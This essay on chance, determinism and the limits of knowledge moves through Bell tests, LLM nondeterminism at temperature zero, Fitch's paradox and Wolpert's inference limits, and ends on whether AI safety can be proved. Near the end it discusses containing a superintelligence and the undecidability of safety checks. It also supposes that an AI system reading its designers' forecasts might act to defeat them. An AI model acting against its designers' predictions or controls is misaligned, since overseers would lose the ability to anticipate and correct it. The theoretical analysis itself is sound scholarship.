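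The argument does not require determinism, however. As Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem*, the particles might carry only probabilities. The four numbers then become averages between −1 and 1, and the limit of 2 still holds. So a theory in which each particle behaves by chance, independently of what happens to its distant partner, fails along with the deterministic ones.

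### Two computers that cannot talk

Jaynes objected first that Bell had mistaken an inference for a physical influence. If you draw two balls from an urn and learn that the second was red, you should revise the probability that the first was red, although the second draw cannot have affected the first. Jaynes argued that, in the same way, learning Alice's result changes what you should expect of Bob's without anything having travelled between them. He was right about urns, but correlations between draws from an urn stay within the limit of 2. The calculation above also uses only multiplication and averages, so it cannot depend on misreading a conditional probability. Jaynes also objected that Bell had left out hidden causes that change with time, such as ones that oscillate, so that the result depends on the exact moment of measurement.

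Steve Gull, a physicist at Cambridge, answered him at the same meeting with a programming problem. You can load any programs onto two computers, including identical pseudorandom generators with the same seed, but the computers cannot communicate afterward. Each receives a series of angles and must answer every one with +1 or −1. No pair of programs can make the products of their answers average −cos θ for all pairs of angles. Gull's proof of this had a gap, which Gill (2020) later filled in *Gull's theorem revisited*. The programs could include hidden causes of any complexity, even ones that change from one trial to the next, so the second objection fails too.

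This greatly weakens the argument from the hundred programs. A program can imitate the clicks of a detector, but two separated programs cannot imitate the quantum correlations. No experiment can exclude every cause, but an experiment can exclude a very large class of causes at once, including causes nobody has thought of. Jaynes saw that Gull's result was serious. He conceded that local causes might reproduce the quantum predictions only if later events helped to determine earlier ones, and he asked for a year to look for a hidden assumption in the proof.

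### What the experiments found

Stuart Freedman and John Clauser ran the first test in 1972, and nearly every test since has agreed with quantum theory. Until 2015, every test left at least one of two loopholes open. If the two sides are too close together or too slow, a signal could carry Alice's setting to Bob's device in time to affect his result (the locality loophole). If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they catch may be an unrepresentative sample (the detection loophole).

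Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes. They used one electron in each of two diamonds, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart on the Delft campus. Each electron emitted a photon into an optical fibre leading to a third laboratory between them. When the detectors there registered the right pattern of photons, the electrons were in the joint state that Bell's argument requires and a trial could begin. Only about six attempts in a billion succeeded, which gave a few trials an hour.

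Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the two diamonds. Each laboratory picked its setting at random and finished its measurement within that time, so no signal from the other could have arrived early enough to affect the result. Every trial also produced a result on both sides, so missing results could not have biased the sample.

After 245 trials in 220 hours, Hensen and colleagues found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. The probability that a local model would produce a violation at least this large was 0.039, even if the devices could remember all earlier trials. That is fairly weak evidence by itself, but the case is much stronger because two other groups found violations with photons less than three months later, according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), which reports a second run at Delft. Older experiments had also measured S far more precisely, including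 one in 1998 that obtained 2.73 ± 0.02 but left the detection loophole open.

### What survives

People often summarise these results by saying that "local realism" is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony call this phrase misleading because it suggests that we can keep locality just by giving up predetermined results. The experiments rule out any theory in which each result depends only on nearby causes, each measurement has one result, and the settings are independent of the hidden causes. A theory that drops any one of these conditions may survive.

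The de Broglie–Bohm theory drops the first assumption. Its particles always have definite positions and move deterministically, but the setting of one device can affect the result at a distant one. Many-worlds theories drop the second, because they hold that every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in a different world. None of these theories includes physical chance.

A third option, called superdeterminism, is to deny that the settings are independent. According to Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, the term now covers any physical theory that systematically violates this independence. At Delft, whatever fixed the output of the random number generators would also need to have been correlated with the state of the electrons, in just the way that produces the quantum statistics. Most physicists dismiss this quickly. *Statistical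 independence and superdeterminism* calls it conspiratorial, and "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific. A few serious defenders of superdeterminism say that intuitions from classical physics are a poor guide here.

The experiments are also consistent with real chance, but only in a form that violates Bell's locality condition. They therefore don't show that the world contains chance or that some events have no cause, and Jaynes was right on this narrower point.

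### Chance in the world

Still, chance may be real. Philosophers define an objective chance as a probability that belongs to a physical situation, whatever anyone thinks about it. *Probability and Chance* points out that believing the physical probability of a hurricane is high is different from expecting a hurricane, so some rule has to connect the two.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed such a rule in 1980 and named it the Principal Principle. If you know that the chance of an outcome is x, and know nothing else that bears on it, you should believe in the outcome to degree x. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, Barrett and Chen (2025) offer a way to derive the rule without assuming it.

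In the coin-flipper example, the robot's better view justified a different probability from the person's. But under this rule, if an atom has a 50% chance of decaying within the hour, a better view of the atom would not justify the robot in saying 90%.

Jaynes would probably have called this the mind projection fallacy, and he would be right if the only reason for believing in chance were that nobody has found a cause. But a physicist can also propose chance as a hypothesis, with definite numbers, and compare the whole theory with its rivals. Jaynes also used the urn against Karl Popper's view that probabilities are physical propensities. The example shows that some probabilities express only inferences, but not that all of them do.

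Suppose chance is real and nothing in the present settles whether the atom will decay. Then there is not yet a fact to be ignorant of. A person who knows the atom's state and its chance of decaying isn't missing any fact that would settle the matter, but is still uncertain. An hour later, the atom either has decayed or hasn't. If the person doesn't look, he is ignorant in the same way as someone who has flipped a coin and covered it without looking.

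Some philosophers hold that statements about the future are already true or false, even where chance governs what happens. On that view, there is already a fact about the atom's future, and everybody is ignorant of it. Claim (1) holds both on this view and on the view that the future is open. But if the future is open, some uncertainty is not ignorance, so the slogan doesn't apply to it and claim (1) may cover less than it seemed to.

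### Eighty answers to one question

Language models look like promising candidates for unpredictability of this kind, because they often give different answers to the same question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one, usually with a pseudorandom generator. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers still vary.

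In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues investigated why a model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero. They gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

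Many engineers blamed the order in which the chip adds numbers. They thought that thousands of small calculations run at the same time and the chip adds up their results in whatever order they finish. The order would matter because computers round off numbers. If you add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, you get 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If you first subtract 10²⁰ from itself and then add 0.1, you get 0.1.

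He's team agreed that rounding played a part but not that the race was the cause. When they multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical to the last digit. The order of addition did vary on a working server, but for another reason. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and how it divides up its sums depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A different order gives slightly different rounding, which can change which token is chosen when two are closely matched, and every later token depends on that choice.

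The team rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out the same, but the change makes the model slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without the change and 55 seconds with it, which fell to 42 after the team improved one of the operations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on the same method.

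Hardware differences are another ordinary source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips a model runs on can also change its answers. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

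The user and the server are like the person and the robot at the coin-flipper. To the user, the choice between "Queens" and "New York City" looked like chance, but someone with a record of every request on the server could have rerun the calculation and got the same words. Horace He and his colleagues complain that engineers tend to dismiss such variation because their systems are "probabilistic" anyway. Jaynes had made the same complaint about physics, quoting the statistician Harold Jeffreys: "acceptance of an inadequate explanation discourages search for a good one."

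A test of one prompt on one model cannot show that physical chance never affects an AI system. A stray particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and an operator can seed the pseudorandom generator from a quantum device, like the ones that picked the settings at Delft. But the rewritten operations did nothing to remove chance from the hardware, and a million tokens still came out without any difference. If physical chance affected those chips, it had no visible effect on the output. An operator who writes down a seed from a quantum device can also repeat the run exactly.

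## Are there facts that no mind inside the world can know?

If the future is open, then whether a given atom will decay is not yet a fact, so claim (3) doesn't cover it. Claim (3) implies only that some possible mind could come to know each fact that does hold. *The Reach of Ignorance* (2019) separates facts that nobody does know from facts that nobody can know. For example, Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, and presumably nobody will ever know whether it was even. But somebody could have counted them, so the example doesn't refute claim (3), which only an unknowable fact would do.

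### "We shall not know"

In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus* (1872), the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued that two questions would never be answered: what matter and force are, and how matter gives rise to consciousness. Scientists were used to saying *ignoramus*, "we do not know", about problems they trusted they might solve later, but he said *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know", about these two.

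Du Bois-Reymond based his argument on an imaginary mind that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had described. This mind knows every force and the position of every particle, and can calculate the whole past and future from them, so the argument did not depend on the poor state of science. The mind could work out how the atoms move in a person's brain when a nerve in his face hurts. Du Bois-Reymond argued that it would still not understand why there is any pain, because motion only produces more motion and the calculation never arrives at a feeling. He also imagined such a mind building a copy of Caesar at the Rubicon, atom by atom. The copy would have Caesar's memories and ambitions, but its maker would not understand how its atoms could think.

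Du Bois-Reymond was more careful than Kelvin was in his remarks about living things, because he kept "we do not know" apart from "we shall not know" and saw that the stronger statement needed its own argument. At the decisive point, though, he wrote that it is "utterly inconceivable how consciousness should result from" the joint action of atoms, which only shows what he himself could conceive. He also conceded near the end that his two questions might be one, so that anyone who understood matter would also see how it can feel.

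The lecture provoked replies for decades. In 1878 the philosopher Joseph Dietzgen quoted another lecturer's reply, "We know and we shall know". That lecturer meant only that human knowledge can grow almost without end but never come any closer to omniscience.

The most famous reply was bolder. As Smith, in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, recounts, the mathematician David Hilbert told a congress in Paris in 1900 that "in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*". In 1930 he spoke in Königsberg to the same scientific society that du Bois-Reymond had addressed, and soon afterwards on the radio. By then he had extended the claim to natural science, and he ended with the slogan "We must know, We will know", in Smith's (2014) translation. (The day before the Königsberg speech, at another meeting in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced the first of his incompleteness theorems, which limit what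 a single system of mathematical rules can prove.)

Hilbert's claim of 1900 was weaker than his slogan. He held that mathematicians can settle every definite problem, but he counted a proof that a problem has no solution under the given conditions as settling it. In this sense, proving a question unanswerable settles it without making the answer knowable. Hilbert also admitted that nobody had proved his conviction.

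### Ferrier's definition

Another defense of claim (3) rests on the meaning of "ignorance". In his *Institutes of Metaphysic* (1854), the Scottish philosopher James Frederick Ferrier argued that a mind can be ignorant only of what some mind could know. He regarded ignorance as a defect, and a mind isn't defective for lacking knowledge that no mind could have. For example, nobody is ignorant of the largest whole number, because there isn't one.

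According to *Ferrier, the unknowable and the origins of idealism*, Ferrier was arguing against his friend William Hamilton, who thought that people are ignorant of things as they are in themselves. Ferrier replied that an object apart from any awareness of it is a contradiction, like a largest whole number. Someone who tries to think of the Nile in a world without observers still thinks of its colour and its banks as an observer would find them.

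If the definition were only a rule about words, it would not help claim (3). An unknowable fact would still be a fact, and people would need another name for their failure to know it. The definition supports claim (3) only if, as Ferrier believed, whatever is unknowable is also contradictory. His example doesn't establish this. Thinking of a river takes a thinker, but it doesn't follow that the river needs one. To refute him, one would need a non-contradictory fact that nobody could know.

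### Fitch's proof

In 1963, the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that such facts exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had sent him the argument in 1945, and in 2005 historians identified the referee as Alonzo Church. Fitch had defined a valuable thing as one a person would desire if she knew a certain truth, and he needed to exclude truths she could not know. He didn't consider the result a paradox. Philosophers took up the proof after W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it in 1976.

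Suppose that Caesar did have an even number of hairs, and that nobody ever knows this. Let p stand for "the number was even", let Kp stand for "somebody at some time knows that p", and let ¬ stand for "not". Then the conjunction "p and ¬Kp" is true. Fitch's proof shows that nobody could know it:

1. Suppose that somebody does know it: K(p and ¬Kp).
2. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows each half of it, so Kp and K¬Kp.
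3. People can know only what is true, so K¬Kp implies ¬Kp.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give Kp and ¬Kp, which is a contradiction.
5. So the supposition in line 1 is false, and nobody knows the conjunction.
6. The argument used no facts about Caesar or about our world, so it holds in every possible situation. It is impossible for anybody to know the conjunction.

But claim (3) implies that somebody could know it, since it is a fact. So claim (3) is false if there is even one truth that nobody ever knows. Anyone who keeps the claim unchanged must accept that every truth is known by somebody at some time. Someone who believes in an omniscient god may not mind this, but most defenders of claim (3) do.

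The proof works because learning the first half of the conjunction makes the second half false. Similarly, you can be silent but can't truthfully say aloud that you are. Caesar could have had an even number of hairs without anybody knowing it, and a contradiction arises only if we suppose that somebody knows both halves. Oddly, Ferrier's definition would therefore count nobody as ignorant of the conjunction, even though it is true and nobody knows it.

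### Attempts to rescue claim (3)

Fitch's proof matters most to philosophers such as Michael Dummett, who explained truth in terms of what people can verify. They wanted to say that every truth can be known without accepting the absurd claim that every truth is known, but the proof seems to show that the first claim implies the second. Timothy Williamson calls this an "embarrassment" for their theories rather than a paradox. Others think such a short argument cannot have refuted so much, but they disagree about where it goes wrong.

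One reply is to change the logic. Mathematicians who identify truth with provability often use intuitionistic logic, which does not allow the step from "p is not false" to "p is true". Williamson showed in 1982 that without this step the argument proves "no truth is unknown" but not "every truth is known". This reply may be tolerable in mathematics, but it is much harder to accept for hairs, because an intuitionist who accepts claim (3) must also accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. If nobody ever finds out whether Caesar's number was even, it follows that it is false that the number was even and also false that it was not even, which is a contradiction. So the intuitionist has to deny that any question stays undecided forever. Williamson pointed out that the intuitionist can still say "not every question gets decided", which is a weaker statement in intuitionistic logic,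 but it is hard to see why anybody should prefer it to the ordinary one.

Dorothy Edgington's reply (1985) distinguishes the situation in which somebody knows something from the situation that the knowledge is about. An onlooker at a card game can know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it. Edgington suggests that, similarly, somebody in another possible situation, where a soldier did count Caesar's hairs, could know that in our situation the number was even and nobody knew. Williamson objects that this person has no causal contact with our situation, and that by "the actual situation" he would mean his own. It is therefore unclear how his thought could be about our situation. Edgington has since defended the idea for knowers whose history overlaps with ours in the relevant respects, a condition that fits the soldier better than a stranger in a wholly different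 universe.

Jonathan Kvanvig (1995) suspected that Fitch's argument contains a fallacy. Anybody might have failed to invent bifocals, including the person who invented them, but it does not follow that "the inventor of bifocals did not invent bifocals" could have been true. Kvanvig thought that Fitch made a similar slip with "nobody" in the conjunction "p is true and nobody knows it". The word covers actual people when we assert the conjunction, but possible people when we ask whether somebody could know it. If "nobody" means "nobody in the actual world" throughout, a merely possible person could know the conjunction. Williamson answered that although "nobody" may cover different people when speakers in different worlds use it, this doesn't show that its meaning shifts when we use it ourselves.

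Neil Tennant (1997) accepted Fitch's proof and proposed a narrower claim, that every truth is knowable unless assuming that somebody knows it leads to a contradiction. Critics complained that his only reason for the exception was to escape the proof, and Williamson tried to construct new counterexamples that the exception would not cover. That dispute continues. But Tennant was right that Fitch's proof leaves open the more interesting question of whether any truths are unknowable because of their subject matter rather than their logical form.

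The proof also rules out very little. It gives no reason to think that p is unknowable, and someone at the Rubicon could have learned it. If the conjunction includes a date, such as "p, and nobody knows p by Monday", somebody can learn all of it on Tuesday. Designers who wonder whether their system will fail on a certain input want to know p, and nothing in the proof prevents them from learning it. If they do, the unknowable conjunction becomes false, so it is no longer a fact that they don't know.

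### Cognitive closure

Thirteen years after he and Hart rediscovered Fitch's proof, Colin McGinn proposed a different sort of limit. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property. For example, a rat can see the walls of a maze, but if the exit is always behind a door with a prime number on it, the rat cannot learn this rule by looking longer, because it cannot form the concept of a prime. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, as people can with monkeys, and McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything. He also insisted that a property is no less real or natural because some mind is closed to it, so he accepted claim (2).

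McGinn's own candidate was du Bois-Reymond's question about consciousness. He thought that some ordinary property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot form the concept of this property. Introspection shows them their experiences but not the brain, while examining a brain shows them cells and chemistry but no experiences. Explaining the cells then requires only more physical concepts.

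Du Bois-Reymond had claimed that even Laplace's all-calculating mind would lack this understanding, while McGinn claimed only that minds like ours lack it. Cognitive closure therefore doesn't refute claim (3), because some other possible mind might have the missing concept. It would be a reason to doubt claim (4) in some cases, because designers who could not form a concept would not acquire it before a deadline.

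The obvious objection is that people can extend what they understand. They write things down, build instruments, divide problems among many people, and use mathematics to reason about things they can't picture. Nobody can visualise the joint state of the two electrons at Delft, but physicists had calculated long before the experiment that such a state could give a value of about 2.83. People can also state the problem of consciousness, whereas rats presumably don't think about prime numbers.

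McGinn could answer that tools help only those who already have the concepts to use them. A rat can't learn astronomy from a telescope, and a child can ask a question without being able to follow the answer. So the objection doesn't prove that human minds are open to everything, but it makes closure very hard to establish in a particular case, because one would need to know the limits of every concept that people could ever form with any tool. The usual evidence is that clever people have failed so far, and Jevons had the same kind of evidence about his number. A mind closed to an explanation may still know the fact that needs explaining. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they had the concepts of modern chemistry.

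### Minds as parts of the world

Unlike the mind Laplace imagined, which only watches the universe, any real predictor is part of it, and its predictions are events that happen there. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert, then at NASA, derived a set of impossibility results from little more than this fact. He wanted to describe observation, prediction, memory and control with the same mathematics.

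He starts with the set U of all possible histories of the universe, where each history u covers all of space and time and obeys the laws of physics, whatever they are. Anything that can vary from one history to another is a function of u. For example, Γ(u) might be whether the sky over Greenwich is clear or cloudy at noon. The person or machine trying to find out about Γ is called an inference device, and it consists of two functions:

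- the setup X(u), which covers the question that the device faces and the arrangement of its instruments
- the answer Y(u), which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with both answers occurring somewhere in U

The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history u with X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ. This means that for each question "Does Γ have the value γ?", some setup guarantees that the device answers correctly.

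Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates the definition with a universe that has only three possible histories. With weather in place of his numbers, it looks like this:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Sky Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Will it be clear?" | yes | clear |
| b | "Will it be cloudy?" | no | clear |
| c | "Will it be clear?" | no | cloudy |

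The device infers the weather, because its answer is right in all three histories. But its success with the second question is partly luck. In this tiny universe, nobody asks "Will it be cloudy?" on a day that turns out cloudy, so a device that always answers "no" to that question is never wrong. Wolpert's definition allows such luck, which makes his impossibility results stronger, because a device that cannot do something under these lenient rules cannot do it under stricter ones either.

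Wolpert made answering questions part of the definition to avoid counting too many things as knowledge. Some standard theories can treat a rock on the moon as knowing whether it is in sunlight, just because the rock's temperature depends on sunlight. The rock cannot answer a question about the sun, so it isn't an inference device.

### The question that every device gets wrong

Now let Γ be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Γ, the device must correctly answer the question "Is your answer 'no'?" A "yes" is wrong because the device has not answered "no", and a "no" is wrong because it has. Formally, the device needs a setup in which Y = 1 exactly when Y = −1. Y always has exactly one of these values, so no history satisfies this condition, and no device can infer its own answer in this sense.

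This is more than a word game, because Wolpert has a version for Laplace in which the question is only about the state of the universe and never mentions an answer. Suppose the state of the universe at 11 fixes its state at noon, and vice versa. We list the noon states that follow from every state at 11 in which Laplace is thinking "yes". At 10 we ask him whether the universe at noon will be in a state that is not on the list, and he has to decide by 11. If he decides on "yes", the noon state will be on the list, and if he decides on anything else, it won't be, so he is wrong either way.

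A machine can produce the same effect. A forecaster must display, by 11, an answer to the question "Will the lamp be on at noon?" The machine reads the display and switches the lamp off at noon if the answer was "yes" and on if it was "no". Even if the forecaster knows the wiring perfectly and has unlimited computing power, any answer he displays will be wrong. He could get around this by changing the question to "Will the lamp be off at noon?", because "yes" would then switch the lamp off and be correct. To prevent this, the machine should also read the question and reverse whatever the forecast implies.

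Building better devices doesn't remove the limit. Laplace might design a second mind to handle the questions the first can't answer, a third for those the second can't, and a supervisor to choose among them. The whole team is then one device with one final answer, so the proof still applies. The limit holds however fast the team computes, and even if its signals travel faster than light. Wolpert's proof doesn't assume chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, or quantum chance, and it holds even in a universe with finitely many states. He compares the result to the halting problem, a limit on what computer programs can determine about other programs, but his devices may be more powerful than any computer.

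### Two minds, and two strong ones

The lamp is still knowable, because a second person who watches the display can tell at 11 what the lamp will do at noon. Wolpert's proof shows that for every device there is some variable it cannot infer, but not that any single variable is beyond all devices. Claim (3) requires only that each fact be knowable by some possible mind, not that one mind could know them all. Wolpert also proves that if U is countable, then for any variable with at least three possible values there is a device that infers it. This is weak reassurance, because such a device may be just a pair of mathematical functions that nobody could build. Still, the theorem about a device's own answers does not refute claim (3). It refutes only the idea that one mind inside the world could be certain of answering every question about it.

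Wolpert's next result is about two independent devices, Alice and Bob, meaning that each can be asked any question regardless of what the other is asked. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice's answer is "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob's answer is "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. Two independent devices therefore cannot each infer the other, and in a group of such devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

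He also defines a stronger ability called strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and correctly answer any question about what the other will then conclude. This is like one computer running another's programs. No two devices can strongly infer each other, and here the proof doesn't need them to be independent. In the abstract of his 2007 paper, Wolpert writes that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. If there were two, each would have to be able to strongly infer the other.

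These limits also apply to control. A controller forces some variable to match its output, as when a thermostat's setting determines the temperature of a room, and Wolpert shows that this fits the definition of inferring the variable. So every controller has something it cannot control. For example, no controller can make its output match the reverse of that output. A designer who tried to escape the limits on prediction by forcing events to match the forecast would face the same limits.

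### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The lamp machine depends on reading the forecast. If the forecaster displays "yes" but writes "it will be off" on a note in his pocket, the note is always right, because the machine reacts only to the display. He knows what the lamp will do but cannot announce it where the machine can read it. He would lose this knowledge only if the machine could read his thoughts.

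Some forecasts stay true even after everyone has read them. Suppose 6,000 cars would cross a bridge if there were no forecast, and one driver stays at home for every two cars in the forecast. A forecast of 6,000 would keep 3,000 drivers away, so only 3,000 would cross. But a forecast of 4,000 would keep 2,000 away, and 4,000 would cross. A forecast that comes true always exists when the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, and stays within the range of possible forecasts. As the forecast rises from the bottom of the range to the top, the outcome starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal somewhere. The lamp has no such point because it jumps between two states. Wolpert himself rejects an older claim that no prediction can allow for the effect of people learning it, and notes that engineers who design adaptive control systems do this routinely.

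The theorems also concern guaranteed answers, and some of them become much weaker when a device only has to be right most of the time. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. He averages it over the questions about a variable, using the best setup for each. Two devices that can face any combination of questions cannot infer each other perfectly, but he constructs a case in which both come arbitrarily close to 1 by making the troublesome combinations very rare. If each device has two equally likely setups, chosen independently of the other's, the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. Both can then reach 1/2, for example, if each answers one question about the other device perfectly and guesses on the second question. Allowing some errors doesn't help with the question "Is your answer 'no'?", which a device gets wrong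 every time.

An AI system that could read its designers' forecasts of its behaviour might act like the lamp machine, or like the drivers at the bridge. The designers could keep a forecast out of its reach, or look for one that would stay true after the system read it. They don't need these precautions for most particular facts, because a network's output for a given input usually doesn't depend on what anybody has predicted. The theorems guarantee that for any group of designers there is some variable they can't know, but they give no reason to think the designers care about that variable.

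## Can anyone prove in advance that an AI system is safe?

Several computer scientists have argued that nobody can establish in advance whether an AI system will do harm. They rely mainly on theorems from the 1930s and 1950s about what one computer program can determine about another. The theorems are true, but they rule out less than the people who apply them to AI tend to claim.

### The halting problem

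Some programs halt, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that prints "hello" again and again. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose a program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first exception. Mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found an exception, so nobody knows whether this program would ever halt. Running it for a year may not help, because a program that is still running might halt a minute later.

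The halting problem is to find one method that takes any program and any input and always determines, in a finite time, whether the program halts on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method. Suppose somebody offers you one, in the form of a program called H. You can then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input and works in two steps:

1. D runs H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
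2. If H answers "it halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it never halts", D stops at once.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H answers that D halts, and halts if H answers that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it doesn't solve the halting problem. D resembles the lamp machine in the previous section, except that D contains a copy of the forecaster and doesn't need to read a display.

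Turing's proof shows that every checker gets some program wrong, but not that there is one program every checker gets wrong. A programmer could add D to H as a special case, but there would then be a new program that the amended H gets wrong. For any single program, either a checker that always answers "it halts" or one that always answers "it never halts" must be right, even if we don't know which, so "undecidable" describes a class of questions rather than a single question.

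### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to prove that no program can correctly classify every program as safe or harmful. For any program P, one can build a second program that runs P in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful if P halts. This second program is safe exactly if P never halts. A checker that correctly classified every program could therefore determine whether any P halts, which no program can do.

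For example, let P be the search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and let the harmful instruction delete a hospital's records. The combined program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. A universal safety checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with many other open problems in mathematics.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human. They assume that it could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as a control program letting the system act if and only if the action will not harm people. They conclude that no single algorithm can do this in every case.

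This follows, but the claim is narrower than their title suggests, because their definition also requires the control program never to block anything harmless. A cautious control program could block whatever it can't prove harmless. It would sometimes block a safe program, perhaps including the one that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, but it would never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that any practical checker will have some error rate, however small. Under the theorem, all of those errors could be refusals of safe programs. A control program that blocks everything is useless, so the practical value of this approach depends on how many useful programs people can prove harmless.

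Assuming that a superintelligence could run any program doesn't show that it would ever run a harmful one. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, including the one that may delete the hospital's records. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that people use smartphones without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and that they are right to be confident for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable because such a machine would be so powerful and adaptable, which has little to do with the halting problem.

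### Rice's theorem and Gödel's

The same argument applies to many properties besides harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and it concerns what programs do if it depends only on which outputs they give for which inputs. It is undecidable, for example, whether a program accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it fits on one page, which is easy to decide.

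To prove Rice's theorem, suppose that a program which runs forever on every input lacks the property in question, and choose some program Q that has it. Then build a program that first runs P and, if P halts, behaves exactly like Q from then on. This program has the property if P halts and lacks it if P doesn't, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. (If the endless program has the property, choose a Q that lacks it.)

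McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, applies Rice's theorem to AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing databases. He counts the actions as part of the output and concludes that no algorithm can determine, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether its actions will comply with a given policy. He proposes instead that the agent's program only be able to submit requests in a fixed format, which a separate gatekeeper grants or refuses. The gatekeeper checks whether each request has permission, which a simple program can always determine, and doesn't have to predict what the agent's program will eventually do.

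Unlike Rice's theorem, which is about algorithms, the theorems Kurt Gödel published in 1931 are about proofs. They apply to any system of mathematical rules that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. If such a system is consistent, meaning that its rules never lead to a contradiction, it can neither prove nor disprove some statements, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

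Once designers have fixed their rules of proof, there is a safe program that those rules cannot prove safe. Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs under the rules, one after another, and does something harmful only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the rules are consistent, no such proof exists and the program is safe. But proving the program safe would also prove the rules consistent, and the rules cannot prove their own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, infers that an AI system may be safe even though its designers cannot prove it under their rules.

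This limit does concern a single program, but it is not very worrying. Nobody would build the program except to demonstrate this limit, and a stronger set of rules can prove the program safe. Anyone who trusts the original rules enough to rely on their proofs presumably already believes that the rules are consistent.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes a bolder claim, based on Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour, as well as irreducible behaviour, which nobody can predict with much less work than running the system. The theorems alone support "could" better than "will", because a system that can run any program may never run the ones that behave in these ways.

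### All programs and this program

Gumbau Mezquita's central theorem is that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive artificial general intelligence (AGI) infallibly, completely and tractably. He takes AGI to include the ability to run any program and to modify itself without limit. An infallible and complete algorithm would approve every safe system and no unsafe one, and a tractable algorithm would do this with a feasible amount of computation.

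The main reply to this theorem and the others is that they rule out only a single method that works for all programs. Someone may still be able to prove a particular program safe, and designers don't need to be able to check every program, because they choose what to build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that although nobody can write a checker for arbitrary AI systems, designers can build any number of provably safe ones by starting with parts they have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety.

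Alfonseca and colleagues mention that engineers already verify some programs this way, for example in train scheduling. They think the method is useless for a superintelligence because it works only for very restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would work on problems like epidemics and poverty.

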